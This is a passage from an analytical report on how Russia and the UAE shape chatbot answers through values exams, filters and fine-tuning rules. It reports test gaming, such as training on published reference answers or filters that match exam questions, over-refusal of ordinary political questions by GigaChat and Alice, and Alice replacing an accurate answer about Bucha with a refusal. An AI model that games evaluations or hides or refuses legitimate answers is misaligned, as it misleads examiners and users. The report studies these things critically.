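A fully compliant model gives 1,000 good answers. On average the evaluator wrongly fails 50 of them (1,000 × 0.05), which leaves 950, exactly the pass mark. If the errors are independent, the number of them varies from exam to exam with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7. The model passes if the evaluator makes 50 mistakes or fewer, which happens about 54 percent of the time, and fails the other 46 percent.

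Small changes in the evaluator's accuracy make a very large difference:

| Share of good answers that the evaluator wrongly fails | Chance that a fully compliant model fails the exam |
|---|---|
| 3 percent | Less than 0.1 percent |
| 4 percent | About 5 percent |
| 5 percent | About 46 percent |
| 6 percent | About 90 percent |

If the pass mark were 90 percent, the threshold that China's standard uses for sampled answers, the compliant model with a 5 percent error rate would almost never fail. A longer exam with a 95 percent pass mark would not help, because the model's average score would still equal the pass mark.

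Evaluators also pass some bad answers. Suppose an evaluator never fails a good answer but passes half of the bad ones. A model with 100 bad answers would then score 950 on average, and would have the same chance of passing as the fully compliant model had with the first evaluator. A score near the pass mark is therefore weak evidence of whether a model complies, unless the examiner has measured both kinds of error.

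The institute could do this by having people mark a sample of answers and comparing their verdicts with the evaluator's. It could also have people reread every answer the evaluator fails. In the example, rereading about 50 answers would take perhaps a day and remove nearly all the unfair failures.

The calculation assumes that errors are random, but real evaluators probably repeat the same kinds of mistakes. An evaluator might regularly fail long answers, or answers that mention an opposing view before rejecting it. A developer whose model writes in that style would keep failing, and would learn to train it towards whatever style the evaluator accepts. This could make the answers blunter and more one-sided than the values require.

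On 26 November SecurityLab's *Российский ИИ по обязанности* (2026) reported that the ministry wants stricter rules in four fields, where Russian models would be mandatory. If only status holders may sell in those fields, a developer that is unfairly failed in the exam would lose the whole market there.

### The plan to rank the values

The Kremlin may soon give an official answer to conflicts like the driver's. Alexander Kharichev, who heads the presidential department that monitors social processes, said in November that a bill on patriotic upbringing and civic education would rank traditional values. "Sovereignty values" would be at its core, including patriotism, the continuity of generations and responsibility for the fate of one's homeland. He called the bill "almost ready", according to Meduza's *Kremlin plans to rank Russia's 'traditional values'* (2026).

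The decree lists life first, patriotism fourth and mercy twelfth, but the order has no stated legal meaning. The bill would formally rank patriotism above life and mercy.

An author who consulted such a ranking would have good reason to choose the second reference answer, that the country's need comes first. A model that advised the driver to stay with his mother could then pass the exam one year and fail it the next, although neither the model nor the decree had changed. Its developer would have to retrain it to recommend the contract, or at least to stop recommending against it.

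This depends on whether the people who write the tasks follow the ranking. The bill concerns education, and Kharichev did not mention AI in his reported remarks. But it would be odd for the state to teach schoolchildren one order of values and test models on another, especially since Digital Economy has named education among the first fields for models with a status.

Even a ranked list would leave authors some discretion. It would settle conflicts between core values and other values, such as between patriotism and human rights, but not conflicts between core values. The continuity of generations is a core value, and a son who cares for his dying mother arguably serves it, so an author could defend either of the first two reference answers with a core value.

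Another bill could affect the half of the exam that concerns Russian legislation. Meduza reports that a State Duma committee has approved fines for breaking existing bans on distributing material that "discredits" traditional values. The bill's sponsors say the fines would apply to the owners of social networks, not their users. As such laws multiply, an examiner can fail more answers as unlawful without having to interpret the values.

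### Training to the test

If the institute publishes its tasks with the reference answers, a developer could fine-tune its model to score almost perfectly on them while the model behaves as before on everything else. The limit on updates makes this problem worse, since a published set of tasks could stay in use for a year or longer.

Training a model just to pass the test would still serve the government's purpose if the training also changed the model's answers on other subjects, as it did in the experiment by Graham and colleagues. A developer that wants to change its model as little as possible could try to prevent this by mixing ordinary answers on related subjects into the training data.

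The institute could guard against memorised answers by keeping some tasks secret or rewording the published ones. Unlimited API access makes both easy. If a model did well on the published tasks and much worse on new ones, the institute would know that the model had memorised answers.

But Yandex's argument for openness is a good one, because a developer that cannot see the tasks cannot dispute an unreasonable reference answer or prepare for the exam in good faith. Publication would also show outsiders what the Russian state regards as the right answer on the army, the family or Soviet history, in far more detail than Decree 809 provides, and they could put the same questions to foreign models. A sensible compromise would be to publish a large set of examples with their reference answers and examine models on unpublished tasks of the same kinds.

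### Whether a filter could pass

A developer might prefer to filter its model's output instead of changing the model. Large Russian developers already have tools that block forbidden requests and control answers, according to SecurityLab. In August the ministry hoped to build on that experience.

An examiner who works only through an API may not be able to tell whether an answer comes from the model or from a filter. In their slides on certifying text models, *Инструментальные средства сертификации текстовых моделей искусственного интеллекта*, Los, Tyshuk and Shevtsova of the Russian State University for the Humanities write that if the inside of a model is unknown, an assessment can rest only on whether its answers are right or wrong. Such an assessment would give a filtered answer the same mark as one the model was trained to give.

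How well a filter does on the test depends on the tasks. A stock refusal will pass an item that checks only that the model does not insult the army. The driver's question is harder to pass this way because a refusal matches none of the three reference answers. If the examiner counts refusals as failures, as China's standard does for some questions, a filter that blocked every sensitive subject would fail an exam with many items like the driver's question.

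If the tasks were published, developers could use a more cynical filter that recognises each question and returns the reference answer word for word, without changing the model. Rewording the questions would probably expose it.

To guard against reliance on filters, the August plan would have had developers disclose them and laboratories attack them with prompt injection. TV Rain's summary of the November draft mentions neither measure. If the final rules leave both out, a model could earn a status because of its filters, even if its weights express none of the required values. Users of the developer's own chatbot might not notice, but a ministry or hospital that ran the model on its own servers without the filters would get the answers that the exam was supposed to rule out.

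## How Russian chatbots answer political questions

Russia's leading chatbots already tended to avoid political questions or follow the government's line before any values test existed. Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's assistant, Alice, often refuse to discuss politicians, especially Russian ones. Alice mostly repeats the Kremlin's account of the war in Ukraine when asked in Russian and refuses to answer when asked in English. Much of this refusal seems to come from output filters, and the underlying models can answer more openly.

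### How often the Russian models refused

The most detailed figures come from Noels and colleagues, who compared 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia. They sent each model the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of each of 2,371 politicians, diplomats, activists, soldiers and political scientists. Everyone on the list had Wikipedia articles in the six official languages of the United Nations, so none was very obscure. The team used whichever of those languages a model supported. They tested Sber's GigaChat Max Preview in Russian and English, and YandexGPT 4 Lite, a smaller model from Yandex, in Russian, English, French and Spanish.

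A separate evaluator model then compared each reply with the person's Wikipedia summary and labelled it a match, a mismatch or a refusal. A reply that only sent the user elsewhere counted as a refusal. When the team asked YandexGPT in Russian about Hunter Biden, for example, it replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to Yandex's search page. The team set aside the mismatches, 8.8 percent of replies, because a developer is unlikely to make a model invent facts on purpose.

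Refusals made up only 3.3 percent of all replies, but the Russian models refused far more often:

| Model and language | Refusals repeated word for word | Other refusals | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat, Russian | 33.2% | 0.3% | 33.5% |
| GigaChat, English | 7.5% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| YandexGPT, Russian | 4.0% | 23.0% | 27.0% |
| YandexGPT, Spanish | 21.2% | 4.9% | 26.1% |
| YandexGPT, French | 7.9% | 6.7% | 14.6% |
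| YandexGPT, English | 5.7% | 5.9% | 11.6% |

No other model refused more than 3.4 percent of the requests in Russian, so the language alone doesn't explain the difference. Noels and colleagues suggest that the Russian companies tailored their restrictions to a domestic audience. YandexGPT's high refusal rate in Spanish does not fit this explanation well, since few Russians would use it in Spanish.

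GigaChat and YandexGPT both refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. GigaChat refused 38.1 percent of these requests, compared with 16.0 percent of requests about people born in the United States. YandexGPT refused 30.5 and 13.4 percent, respectively. But GigaChat also refused 28.8 percent of requests about people born in Africa, most of whom matter little to the Kremlin. Its developers apparently restricted talk about politicians in general, and about Russian politicians most of all.

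### Filters, training and ignorance

Nearly all of GigaChat's refusals were word-for-word repeats, which suggests that they came from a filter. A language model's wording is partly random, so it is unlikely to produce exactly the same sentence in response to hundreds of different requests. This isn't proof, since a developer can also train a model to refuse with a fixed sentence.

Refusals whose wording varies are harder to interpret. Some of the replies that Noels and colleagues read said only that the model did not know the person. Such a reply may be honest, and better than an invented biography.

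This explanation partly fits YandexGPT's refusals. The model gave varied refusals to 14.0 percent of requests about people born in Latin America, 11.8 percent for those born in Africa and only 7.2 percent for those born in Russia. A Russian model would plausibly know less about politicians from distant countries. But YandexGPT gave word-for-word refusals to 23.4 percent of requests about people born in Russia and only 2.7 percent for those born in Latin America, which ignorance can hardly explain.

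However, ignorance cannot explain why YandexGPT's varied refusals were about four times as common in Russian as in English, because a Russian model should know at least as much in Russian. Training may have made it more careful in that language. Or some of these replies may have been prepared texts with small differences, which the test for exact repetition would miss. The team acknowledges that its threshold for telling the two kinds apart leaves some ambiguity.

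When the Russian models answered in English, they did not leave out serious accusations against Russians unusually often. For 47 people born in Russia, at least 80 percent of the models that gave a valid description mentioned the same serious crime, such as corruption or a war crime. GigaChat left out that accusation for 8.5 percent of those it described, YandexGPT for 2.1 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4o for 23.4 percent. The comparison excludes anyone a model refused to discuss, and these may well be the people whose records the companies most wanted to avoid.

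A small informal test also points to filters. *iva's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of GigaChat 3, a newer model whose weights Sber has published. The model was run without Sber's chatbot service around it and asked 21 questions that are sensitive in Russia. In Russian, it refused three and gave pro-Russian answers to three more. That refusal rate is low for questions such as who started the war, given that the older GigaChat declined a third of plain requests for a biography. Sber may have changed the model between versions, and another AI model both wrote the questions and judged the answers. Still, the result is consistent with most of the restrictions being outside the weights.

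Alice shows clearer signs of a filter. *Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a novel about a romance between two young men at a Soviet summer camp, conflicted with Russia's laws on "LGBT propaganda". According to T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt*, Alice has information about the book. If a user asks about it indirectly, Alice may start a substantive answer, but the output filter usually cuts it off.

Such filters can be crude enough to block the state's own message. *Generic visuality of war?* (2025) reports that the American image generator Midjourney drew a picture for every request about the war, while Kandinsky, a Russian generator from Sber, refused any request containing the word "Ukraine". Kandinsky also blocked images of Russia's "liberation" of Ukrainian cities, although that is the Kremlin's own term. Sber seems to have been trying to stay out of trouble, since a company that wanted to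 spread propaganda would have allowed those images.

### From silence to the official account

Refusing to answer also drew criticism. In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of the Presidential Human Rights Council, complained that Alice and Marusia, an assistant from the social network VKontakte, would not answer questions about the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk, two Ukrainian regions that Russia claims. They also would not answer questions about the killing of civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, in early 2022. Fadeyev pointed out that ChatGPT did answer, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024). The Lithuanian site Res Publica quotes Yandex's side as explaining that a bad answer would most likely have got the service "banned altogether".

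By early 2026 Alice was answering such questions in Russian, and its answers mostly matched the Kremlin's position. Ihor Samokhodskyi, founder of the research project Policy Genome, tested Alice along with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. His questions, in English, Ukrainian and Russian, covered seven common claims about the war, including whether Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre, whether it hosted secret bioweapons laboratories, and who provoked the conflict. Two evaluators independently scored the 126 answers, according to Res Publica.

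*The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) reports that Alice refused none of the seven questions in Russian and endorsed the Kremlin's account in six of its answers. Alice said, among other things, that the Bucha massacre was staged and that Nazis run Ukraine. In English, it refused six of the seven questions. In Ukrainian, it mostly either refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers, according to *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026).

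Samokhodskyi also made a screen recording of Alice responding to a question in English about Bucha. Alice first wrote that Russian forces were responsible, then within seconds replaced this with a statement that it could not answer. So the model could produce the accurate answer, and some later check removed it. Samokhodskyi concludes in the op-ed *I tested Russia's AI* that the system "is programmed to hide it" and calls Alice an information weapon.

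The recording is good evidence of a filter, but it cannot show who ordered the filter or why. The project's methodology page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, states that the audit does not aim to prove intent or infer causes. The sample is also small. Each chatbot answered each of the seven questions only once per language, so a single answer moves a percentage by 14 points. Six pro-Kremlin answers out of seven is still striking, but it does not show how Alice handles other questions.

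The other chatbots did much better. The four Western ones answered between 86 and 95 percent of the questions accurately and never endorsed propaganda outright. Samokhodskyi considers false balance their main fault. Grok, for example, said that who "provoked" the conflict depends on one's perspective. That question is less clear-cut than the one about Bucha, because a person can hold Russia fully responsible for invading and still discuss what led up to it. DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but in Russian it used the Kremlin's terms in two of seven answers, such as "special military operation" for the invasion.

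Alice therefore seems to have moved from refusing to answer towards giving the official account between 2024 and 2026, at least when asked about the war in Russian. Official pressure is a plausible cause, but Yandex also replaced the underlying model in that period, and nobody outside the company can separate their effects. The Russian Presidential Academy, a state university that trains officials, has since ranked Alice first among chatbots for agreement with "national values", according to Res Publica.

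GigaChat and Alice still refuse to answer even innocent questions about Putin and will not say whether he is a good leader, Anna Ryzhova told Meduza. Ryzhova is a researcher at the University of Passau in Germany who studies how language models are adapted to Russian propaganda. The companies may find refusing safer than praising him. A chatbot can repeat the official account of Bucha, but even a flattering assessment of Putin could contain a phrase that offends somebody in the Kremlin.

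### The Chinese models underneath

Most of the well-known Russian models started as Chinese ones. Yandex says it began training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Qwen-2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to bne IntelliNews, Yandex started its newer model, Alice AI, from the larger Qwen3-235B and says this made a full training cycle about ten times faster. The outlet also reports that tests by Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, traced T-Bank's T-Pro 2.0, MTS's Cotype and the online retailer Wildberries' BerryLM to Qwen.

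GigaChat is the exception. Sber says it trains the model from scratch, but its engineers describe the architecture as modelled on DeepSeek's. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that the latest version also uses Qwen's method of relating words to one another.

A model's architecture specifies how many layers of calculation it has, how they connect and what each one does with the numbers it receives. It contains no text or opinions. If Sber starts with random weights and trains the model on its own data, the views in the model's answers come from that data and from Sber's later training, even if the architecture is identical to DeepSeek's.

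Weights are different because they result from training, so a company that starts from Qwen's weights gets what Qwen learned about Taiwan as well as what it learned about grammar and programming. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) shows that Qwen 2.5 32B would not answer a question that is sensitive in China but answered a similar one about France. In the informal test by iva, Qwen3-235B gave answers favourable to the Chinese Communist Party to 19 of 21 questions that are sensitive in China. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu) also finds substantially higher refusal rates in Chinese models than in foreign ones.

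A Russian model built on Qwen may not inherit all of this. For YandexGPT 5 Pro, Yandex used Alibaba's "base" version of Qwen, which has not been fine-tuned to act as a chatbot. Developers usually teach refusals during fine-tuning, so Yandex may have avoided most of them. A slant from the original training text would already be in the base version, and would remain unless Yandex's own training changed it. The tests of Alice described above were about Ukraine, so they do not show whether it still answers questions about China as Qwen does.

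DeepSeek followed the Kremlin's line in two of seven Russian answers and Alice in six, which suggests that Yandex has added a lot of pro-Kremlin bias itself. A Chinese company has no obvious reason to train its model to say that Bucha was staged. Russian training text is one likely source of such claims. Another is Yandex's search engine, if Alice consults it before answering. Res Publica cites a 2022 study in which Yandex was more likely than Google or Bing to return false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. A chatbot that summarises such results can repeat propaganda even if its training gave it no bias towards it.

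Dependence on China also carries a practical risk. In July 2026 Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sber executive, called Russian-built AI a strategic response to the possible loss of foreign models, according to the Artificial Intelligence Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks* (2026). But in May, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Sber had said it was looking for Chinese chips to run GigaChat. If China cut off new model releases, Russian companies could keep using the weights they had already downloaded, but their models would gradually fall behind.

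### Foreign chatbots in Russia

The Kremlin official Boris Rapoport said in early December 2026 that more than half of Russia's AI users rely on foreign models. If he was right, the answers from Alice and GigaChat affect fewer people than the Kremlin would like.

The analytics arm of the mobile operator Beeline, however, found that Alice reached 67 percent of users in the first quarter of 2026, DeepSeek 29 percent and ChatGPT 7 percent, according to www1.ru's *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (2026). It also found that only one Russian in nine used AI at all. The shares add up to more than 100 percent, so some people used several services, but DeepSeek and ChatGPT together reached at most 36 percent of users.

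The two estimates may measure different things. Beeline's data probably miss many people who reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the sites they visit from the operator. The reported shares also leave out other foreign chatbots, and usage may have changed by December. Rapoport was arguing for urgency, which gave him a reason to prefer a high number. It is also debatable whether Alice is a Russian or a foreign model, since Yandex started it from Qwen's weights.

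Russians have practical reasons to use foreign models. Kuteynikov and Popovets write that YandexGPT, T-Pro and Cotype do not appear on international rankings and are well outside the top ten even on Russian ones. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that GigaChat failed some fairly basic tasks, according to bne IntelliNews.

Russia and the West have both made Western chatbots harder to use in Russia. Nilsson-Julien attributes much of the difficulty to European sanctions and regulatory action after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Samokhodskyi writes that Western AI companies also block some countries, partly to comply with sanctions, and argues that this leaves the market to Yandex and DeepSeek. Users in Russia typically need a VPN and a foreign phone number or bank card to get around such blocks.

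The Russian state has also added pressure, though it has not formally banned ChatGPT. Ryzhova's *Two Faces of Russia's AI Strategy* (*Russian Analytical Digest*, October 2026) contrasts this control at home with Moscow's promotion of AI ethics abroad. According to Meduza, Russia presents its ethics code at forums such as BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, while Russian civil society has no say in the country's AI policy. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, describes a wider tightening of internet censorship in 2025 and 2026, including mechanisms for shutting down mobile internet.

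Russia's values campaign, internet controls and AI restrictions serve similar ends, and Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that they form one coherent system. It mentions a Russian proposal to restrict ChatGPT in the name of traditional values. The chatbots' behaviour looks less coherent, since one official scolded companies for their silence and a Russian image generator refused to draw Russia's victories.

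### What a values requirement could still change

The values condition in the 2026 law may change little in how Alice answers questions about the war. Alice already gave the Kremlin's account in Russian when Samokhodskyi tested it, before the condition was passed. Existing laws, pressure from officials and the fear of a ban were enough to bring this about.

The condition could have more effect on refusals. If declining to answer counts as failing the test, Sber can no longer protect itself by having GigaChat decline, and the model's safest answer would be the one the state's examiners had written. Fadeyev's complaint in 2024 suggests that at least some officials would welcome this.

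It could also affect answers to the moral questions that filters handle badly. A filter can look for "Bucha" or "Putin", but a woman who asks whether it is selfish not to want children may use no word that would trigger the filter. To change the answer she gets reliably, a developer has to change the model's training or its standing instructions. The tests of Russian chatbots described here focused on politicians and the war, so they show little about how closely answers to moral questions already match the decree.

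The state also has less control over published weights than it seems to have over the chatbots. In iva's small test, the version of GigaChat 3 that anyone can download answered most sensitive questions without a pro-Russian slant. The requirement would change this only if the examiners tested the model without Sber's filters.

The requirement does not affect people who use ChatGPT or DeepSeek directly. For them, the Kremlin has to make foreign services harder to reach or rely on the Russian text that foreign models learn from. DeepSeek's two pro-Kremlin answers in Russian suggest that such text may already be having some effect, even though no Russian official has tested the model.

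## The United Arab Emirates: Jais, Falcon and the country's media rules

In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven Gulf monarchies, the state owns, finances or buys from the main AI developers, so it can influence their models without doing what Russia did and writing a list of values into an AI law. The country's best-known Arabic models are Jais and Falcon. Jais's developers have published samples of the rules they used to train it on political questions, which show outsiders what respect for local norms means in practice. Media and cybercrime laws also restrict what people may publish in the UAE, and companies that offer foreign chatbots there have to take account of them.

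### The state as owner, funder and customer

Three organisations build Jais: Inception, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and the American chip company Cerebras. Inception belongs to G42, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, by the American think tank CSIS, calls G42 the country's "national champion" in AI. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother, the government's national security adviser and the head of its biggest sovereign wealth fund, according to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). MBZUAI is state-backed and named after the president.

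The government is also a customer. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced a partnership with Inception in February that starts with AI for procurement and personnel work. Falcon comes from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government.

The state can exert influence through these organisations without leaving a written record, so the developers' technical papers are the best available evidence of what they consider a suitable answer.

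### Competence in Arabic language and culture

Jais's developers argue that global models misread Arabic culture. Preslav Nakov, a professor at MBZUAI who helped lead the work on Jais 2, gave poetry as an example in Khaleej Times' *UAE launches largest Arabic AI model; here's what Jais 2 can do*. He said Western models "simply do not have enough exposure" to interpret symbols and cultural references that Jais handles naturally.

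*Jais 2* (2026) describes how the developers provided that exposure. They trained the model from scratch on more than 600 billion tokens (pieces of words) of Arabic, along with 1.6 trillion tokens of other web text, mathematics and code. They then fine-tuned it on material that included 17 dialects, poetry and questions about Islam. They also collected 64,987 recipes, as well as 5,568 interpretations of dream symbols that came mostly from classical Islamic authorities. A user who dreams of a particular chapter of the Quran can ask Jais what these authorities thought it meant.

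Data such as recipes and poems makes a model more useful to Arabic speakers without limiting what it may say about rulers. But there is not enough Arabic text. For the newest version, described in *Jais 3* (2026), the team further trained K2 Horizon, a general model from the same university. Natural Arabic web text and literature made up only 19 percent of that further training, while translated and synthetic text, some of it generated by Chinese models, made up 44 percent. Google's Gemma generated about 1.4 million questions and answers on the 22 Arab League countries, covering politics and religion as well as food and sport. The team checked some 220,000 of these against evidence, mainly from Arabic Wikipedia. Much of what Jais 3 learned about the Arab world therefore came through foreign models, which makes it harder to argue that a local model is free of foreign assumptions.

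TII, by contrast, advertised that it had trained Falcon Arabic, launched in May 2025, on native Arabic text instead of translations. Falcon-H1 Arabic followed in January 2026. Its largest version, with 34 billion parameters, averaged 74.9 percent on the seven Arabic benchmarks in *State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling with Sparse MoE Fine-Tuning and Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2026). The leader of a public ranking, an Arabic adaptation of a Chinese model twice as large, averaged 75.9 percent. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge, exam performance and reading. One of them, AraTrust, also covers ethics, privacy and offensive language, but a good score on any of them is little indication of how Falcon would answer a question about the UAE's rulers.

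The claim that Western models lack the necessary exposure is now hard to support. In the Jais team's own results on a test of Arabic poetry, the largest Jais 3 model scored 73 percent, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each scored 87 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol also beat Jais 3 by 93 percent to 88 on Alyah, TII researchers' test of the Emirati dialect. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), GPT-5 answered 95 percent of questions correctly and the small version of Jais 2 answered 71 percent.

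The developers have a better case for models that people can download and run themselves. The smallest Jais 3 model, with 0.9 billion parameters, beat every model of similar size on all seven of the team's dialect and translation tests. A school or clinic that cannot send its data abroad may well prefer it to a larger model on a foreign server.

### Rules for political answers

The Jais 2 team wanted the model to handle "culturally sensitive topics", in which it included politics, religion and economics. The team generated 116,000 questions and answers for fine-tuning. About 50,000 covered general dangers such as misinformation and malicious use, and 66,000 covered what the team called regional risks.

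The developers divided the regional risks into 25 topics. Only one has culture in its name. The others include electoral corruption, foreign policy, repression, labour migration, megaprojects, revolutions and assassinations. The developers wrote a set of rules for each topic and gave it to the model that generated the answers. The paper includes the rules for two topics as examples.

Answers about sovereignty disputes should be balanced and avoid charged language. They should represent "the country's" legal, historical or strategic claims fairly, emphasise sovereignty and stability, and promote peaceful solutions. Answers about social inequality should mention relevant government programmes, explain the reasons for official policy and avoid ethnic stereotypes. They should support the views of marginalised people "if supported by data", and note that unequal development can cause resentment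 or disunity. The model must refuse to answer if it cannot follow the rules safely and accurately.

Many of these rules would suit a careful journalist anywhere, but the inequality rules treat the government's reasoning and complaints differently. If a construction worker asks why the migrants who build a city earn so much less than its citizens, the answer should explain the government's reasoning, and should support the worker's complaint only if there are data behind it. The printed rules don't require data for the government's explanation. This difference matters most in countries where independent researchers find it hard to collect data on migrant labour.

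The team made many of the questions challenging or accusatory to teach Jais "how to respond safely to attacks". But an accusation against a government can also be a fair question from someone who has been wronged, and a model trained on enough attacks may respond to that question in the same way.

To check the results, the team used a benchmark by Ashraf, Wang and colleagues (2025), for which native Arabic speakers wrote the regional questions. Another AI model judges each answer by a list of criteria. For regional disputes, one criterion is whether the answer confirms "the country's narrative" and affirms its sovereign rights and historical claims. For example, Iran controls three Gulf islands that the UAE also claims, and an answer that gave both countries' arguments equal weight would hardly confirm the UAE's narrative.

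The benchmark also judges answers from an opposition perspective, which guards against plain loyalty to the government. The Jais 2 team also found that the judge had marked many harmless answers as unsafe. The first criterion had asked only whether the model refused, so the team changed it to accept an unbiased answer as well. In the version used for Jais 3, a refusal or a balanced answer counts as safe from both perspectives. This removes the pressure to take the government's side but gives developers little reason to discourage refusals. China's standard, by contrast, includes questions that a model should answer.

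### What Jais 3 added

Jais 3 inherited almost all of this material. Its developers then added data on religion, national leadership and the model's own identity, which they considered sensitive subjects in the region.

| Safety data used to fine-tune Jais 3 | Examples |
|---|---|
| General and regional sets from Jais 2 | 115,800 |
| Questions about the model's name, maker and nature | 79,300 |
| General safety, translated from a public set or based on prompts by native speakers | 47,500 |
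| Islam and topics related to the UAE | 15,600 |
| Factual questions about the UAE's leadership | 600 |

The set on Islam and the UAE began with 1,761 prompts that an earlier Jais model had answered unsafely or inaccurately. The team generated twelve variants of each. Some were hostile rewordings that the model should still refuse, and others were harmless questions on the same subject that it should answer. Including both kinds is a sensible way to stop a model from refusing a whole subject because some questions about it are dangerous. Two AI models from different companies had to approve each answer, a rule the team adopted after a single judge flagged more than 10,000 factual errors.

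The safety sets supplied only about 0.22 percent of the text in this stage of training, but that is roughly 260,000 examples, far more than the 200 Graham and colleagues used to shift GPT-4.1's politics. Other data may matter too. For example, the team filtered out questions on sensitive political or sectarian topics when it wrote practice questions about Arab law.

The political limits in Jais 3 probably come from this fine-tuning more than from the later stages. In those stages, the team used a form of preference training to stop the model from repeating itself in loops, then rewarded correct answers on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics, code and Arabic grammar. Jais 2 had a broader round of preference training, partly for safety.

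The developers describe the rules for Jais 2 as their own work, and the printed examples cite no law or ministry. But they work for institutions close to the ruling family, so they would hardly need written orders to know which subjects are sensitive. Because the Jais 3 team has released the model's weights from every stage of training, outside researchers can at least ask the same political questions before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers.

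### A stricter prompt in Arabic

The Jais 2 team also wrote a safety system prompt and published it in Arabic and English. The two versions differ on politics. The Arabic version requires complete neutrality on political and cultural topics, and short, general answers that avoid details and do not mention any parties or points of view. The English version has no such rule. It forbids defamatory or hateful content about any person, group, city or country, and bars the model from repeating negative opinions as fact.

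Suppose a user asks in Arabic whether the UAE has armed one side in Sudan's civil war, which the UAE denies. A model that followed the Arabic prompt could not name the two sides or describe the accusation. It could not report the UAE's denial either, since that is also a point of view.

In the team's tests, 11.3 percent of the bigger Jais 2 model's answers counted as unsafe from the government's perspective under the benchmark without the prompt, compared with 0.9 percent with it. By this measure, the prompt blocked most of the political speech that fine-tuning had still allowed. Anyone who downloads Jais 2 can run it without the prompt, but people who use the developers' own app cannot choose the model's instructions.

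According to *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), the developers of the first Jais chatbot also added safety prompts, keyword filters and separate programs that classified questions and answers.

### Media and cybercrime law

UAE speech law gives any company operating in the country reason to be cautious. Federal Decree-Law No. 55 of 2023 sets standards for media content, including in the free zones where many foreign firms have their offices. Content must respect religious beliefs, the system of government, and the state's symbols and institutions, and it must not harm the country's foreign relations. In 2025 the cabinet set fines of up to 1 million dirhams (about $270,000), with the highest fines for offences against religion.

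These standards amount to a values requirement for published content, whatever tool produced it. In September 2025 the UAE Media Council, which enforces them, announced that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without official approval breaks the standards. The rule covers any such depiction, so even a flattering AI-generated portrait of the president would need approval.

The cybercrime law, Federal Decree-Law No. 34 of 2021, adds prison sentences. A person who publishes material online to mock the state or damage its reputation can face up to five years. Spreading false news carries at least one year.

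Users who post a chatbot's answer or picture are most clearly at risk under these laws, because they have published it. It is less clear whether a private reply to a single user counts as media content. A cautious provider may not wait for a court to decide. It can make its image generator refuse requests that name a member of a ruling family, and it can filter jokes about religion from its chatbot's answers. Both measures would hurt its business little compared with losing access to a rich market.

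By deterring criticism online, the laws may also skew the Arabic text that foreign developers collect for training, much as Russia's speech laws do with Russian text.

### A version of ChatGPT for the government

The UAE also wants foreign models adapted to its needs. Albergotti reported on 6 February 2026 that OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government. OpenAI would fine-tune it for the local dialect, and it might have content restrictions. A person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The details were not yet settled.

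Amrani (2026), an analyst who commented on the report, found it odd that the UAE did not rely on its own models, even if they were less advanced. The UAE probably looked abroad because only American and Chinese companies make the most capable models, and a government that wants AI in every office will want one of those. The request suggests that the UAE cares about a model's political line as well as its command of Arabic.

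OpenAI published its limits on such work the same day in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). Under these limits, localisation may change a chatbot's language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires an omission, each affected answer must state what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI must also identify anything it adds. In every deployment, OpenAI also prohibits using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation.

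As written, these limits leave OpenAI little room to build a political line into the chatbot. OpenAI could give it a respectful tone towards the ruling families, but could not make it omit the accusations about Sudan without telling the user. However, the promises about balance and omissions cover services that OpenAI provides directly to consumers, and a chatbot that G42 helps build for civil servants may not count as one. OpenAI's post does not mention the UAE, so this remains unclear.

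OpenAI also has commercial reasons to keep Abu Dhabi happy. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, and Albergotti reported that OpenAI might turn to Abu Dhabi again as it sought another $50 billion. G42 is also OpenAI's partner in a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* calls this the first partnership in a programme to help governments build their own AI capability, "rooted in democratic values", although the UAE has no political parties and its rulers inherit their positions.

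Everyone else in the UAE would keep the global version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI plans to adjust where Emirati law prohibits certain content. In a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, for example, Albergotti writes that a user who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request breaks the law. That user would at least know about the restriction, whereas someone who gets a vague answer from Jais may never realise that anything is missing.

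OpenAI also lets eligible organisations in the UAE run one of its models on computers inside the country, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. This gives customers more control over where their data are processed. The arrangement is separate from the plan to adapt the chatbot's answers.

### Whose culture the models respect

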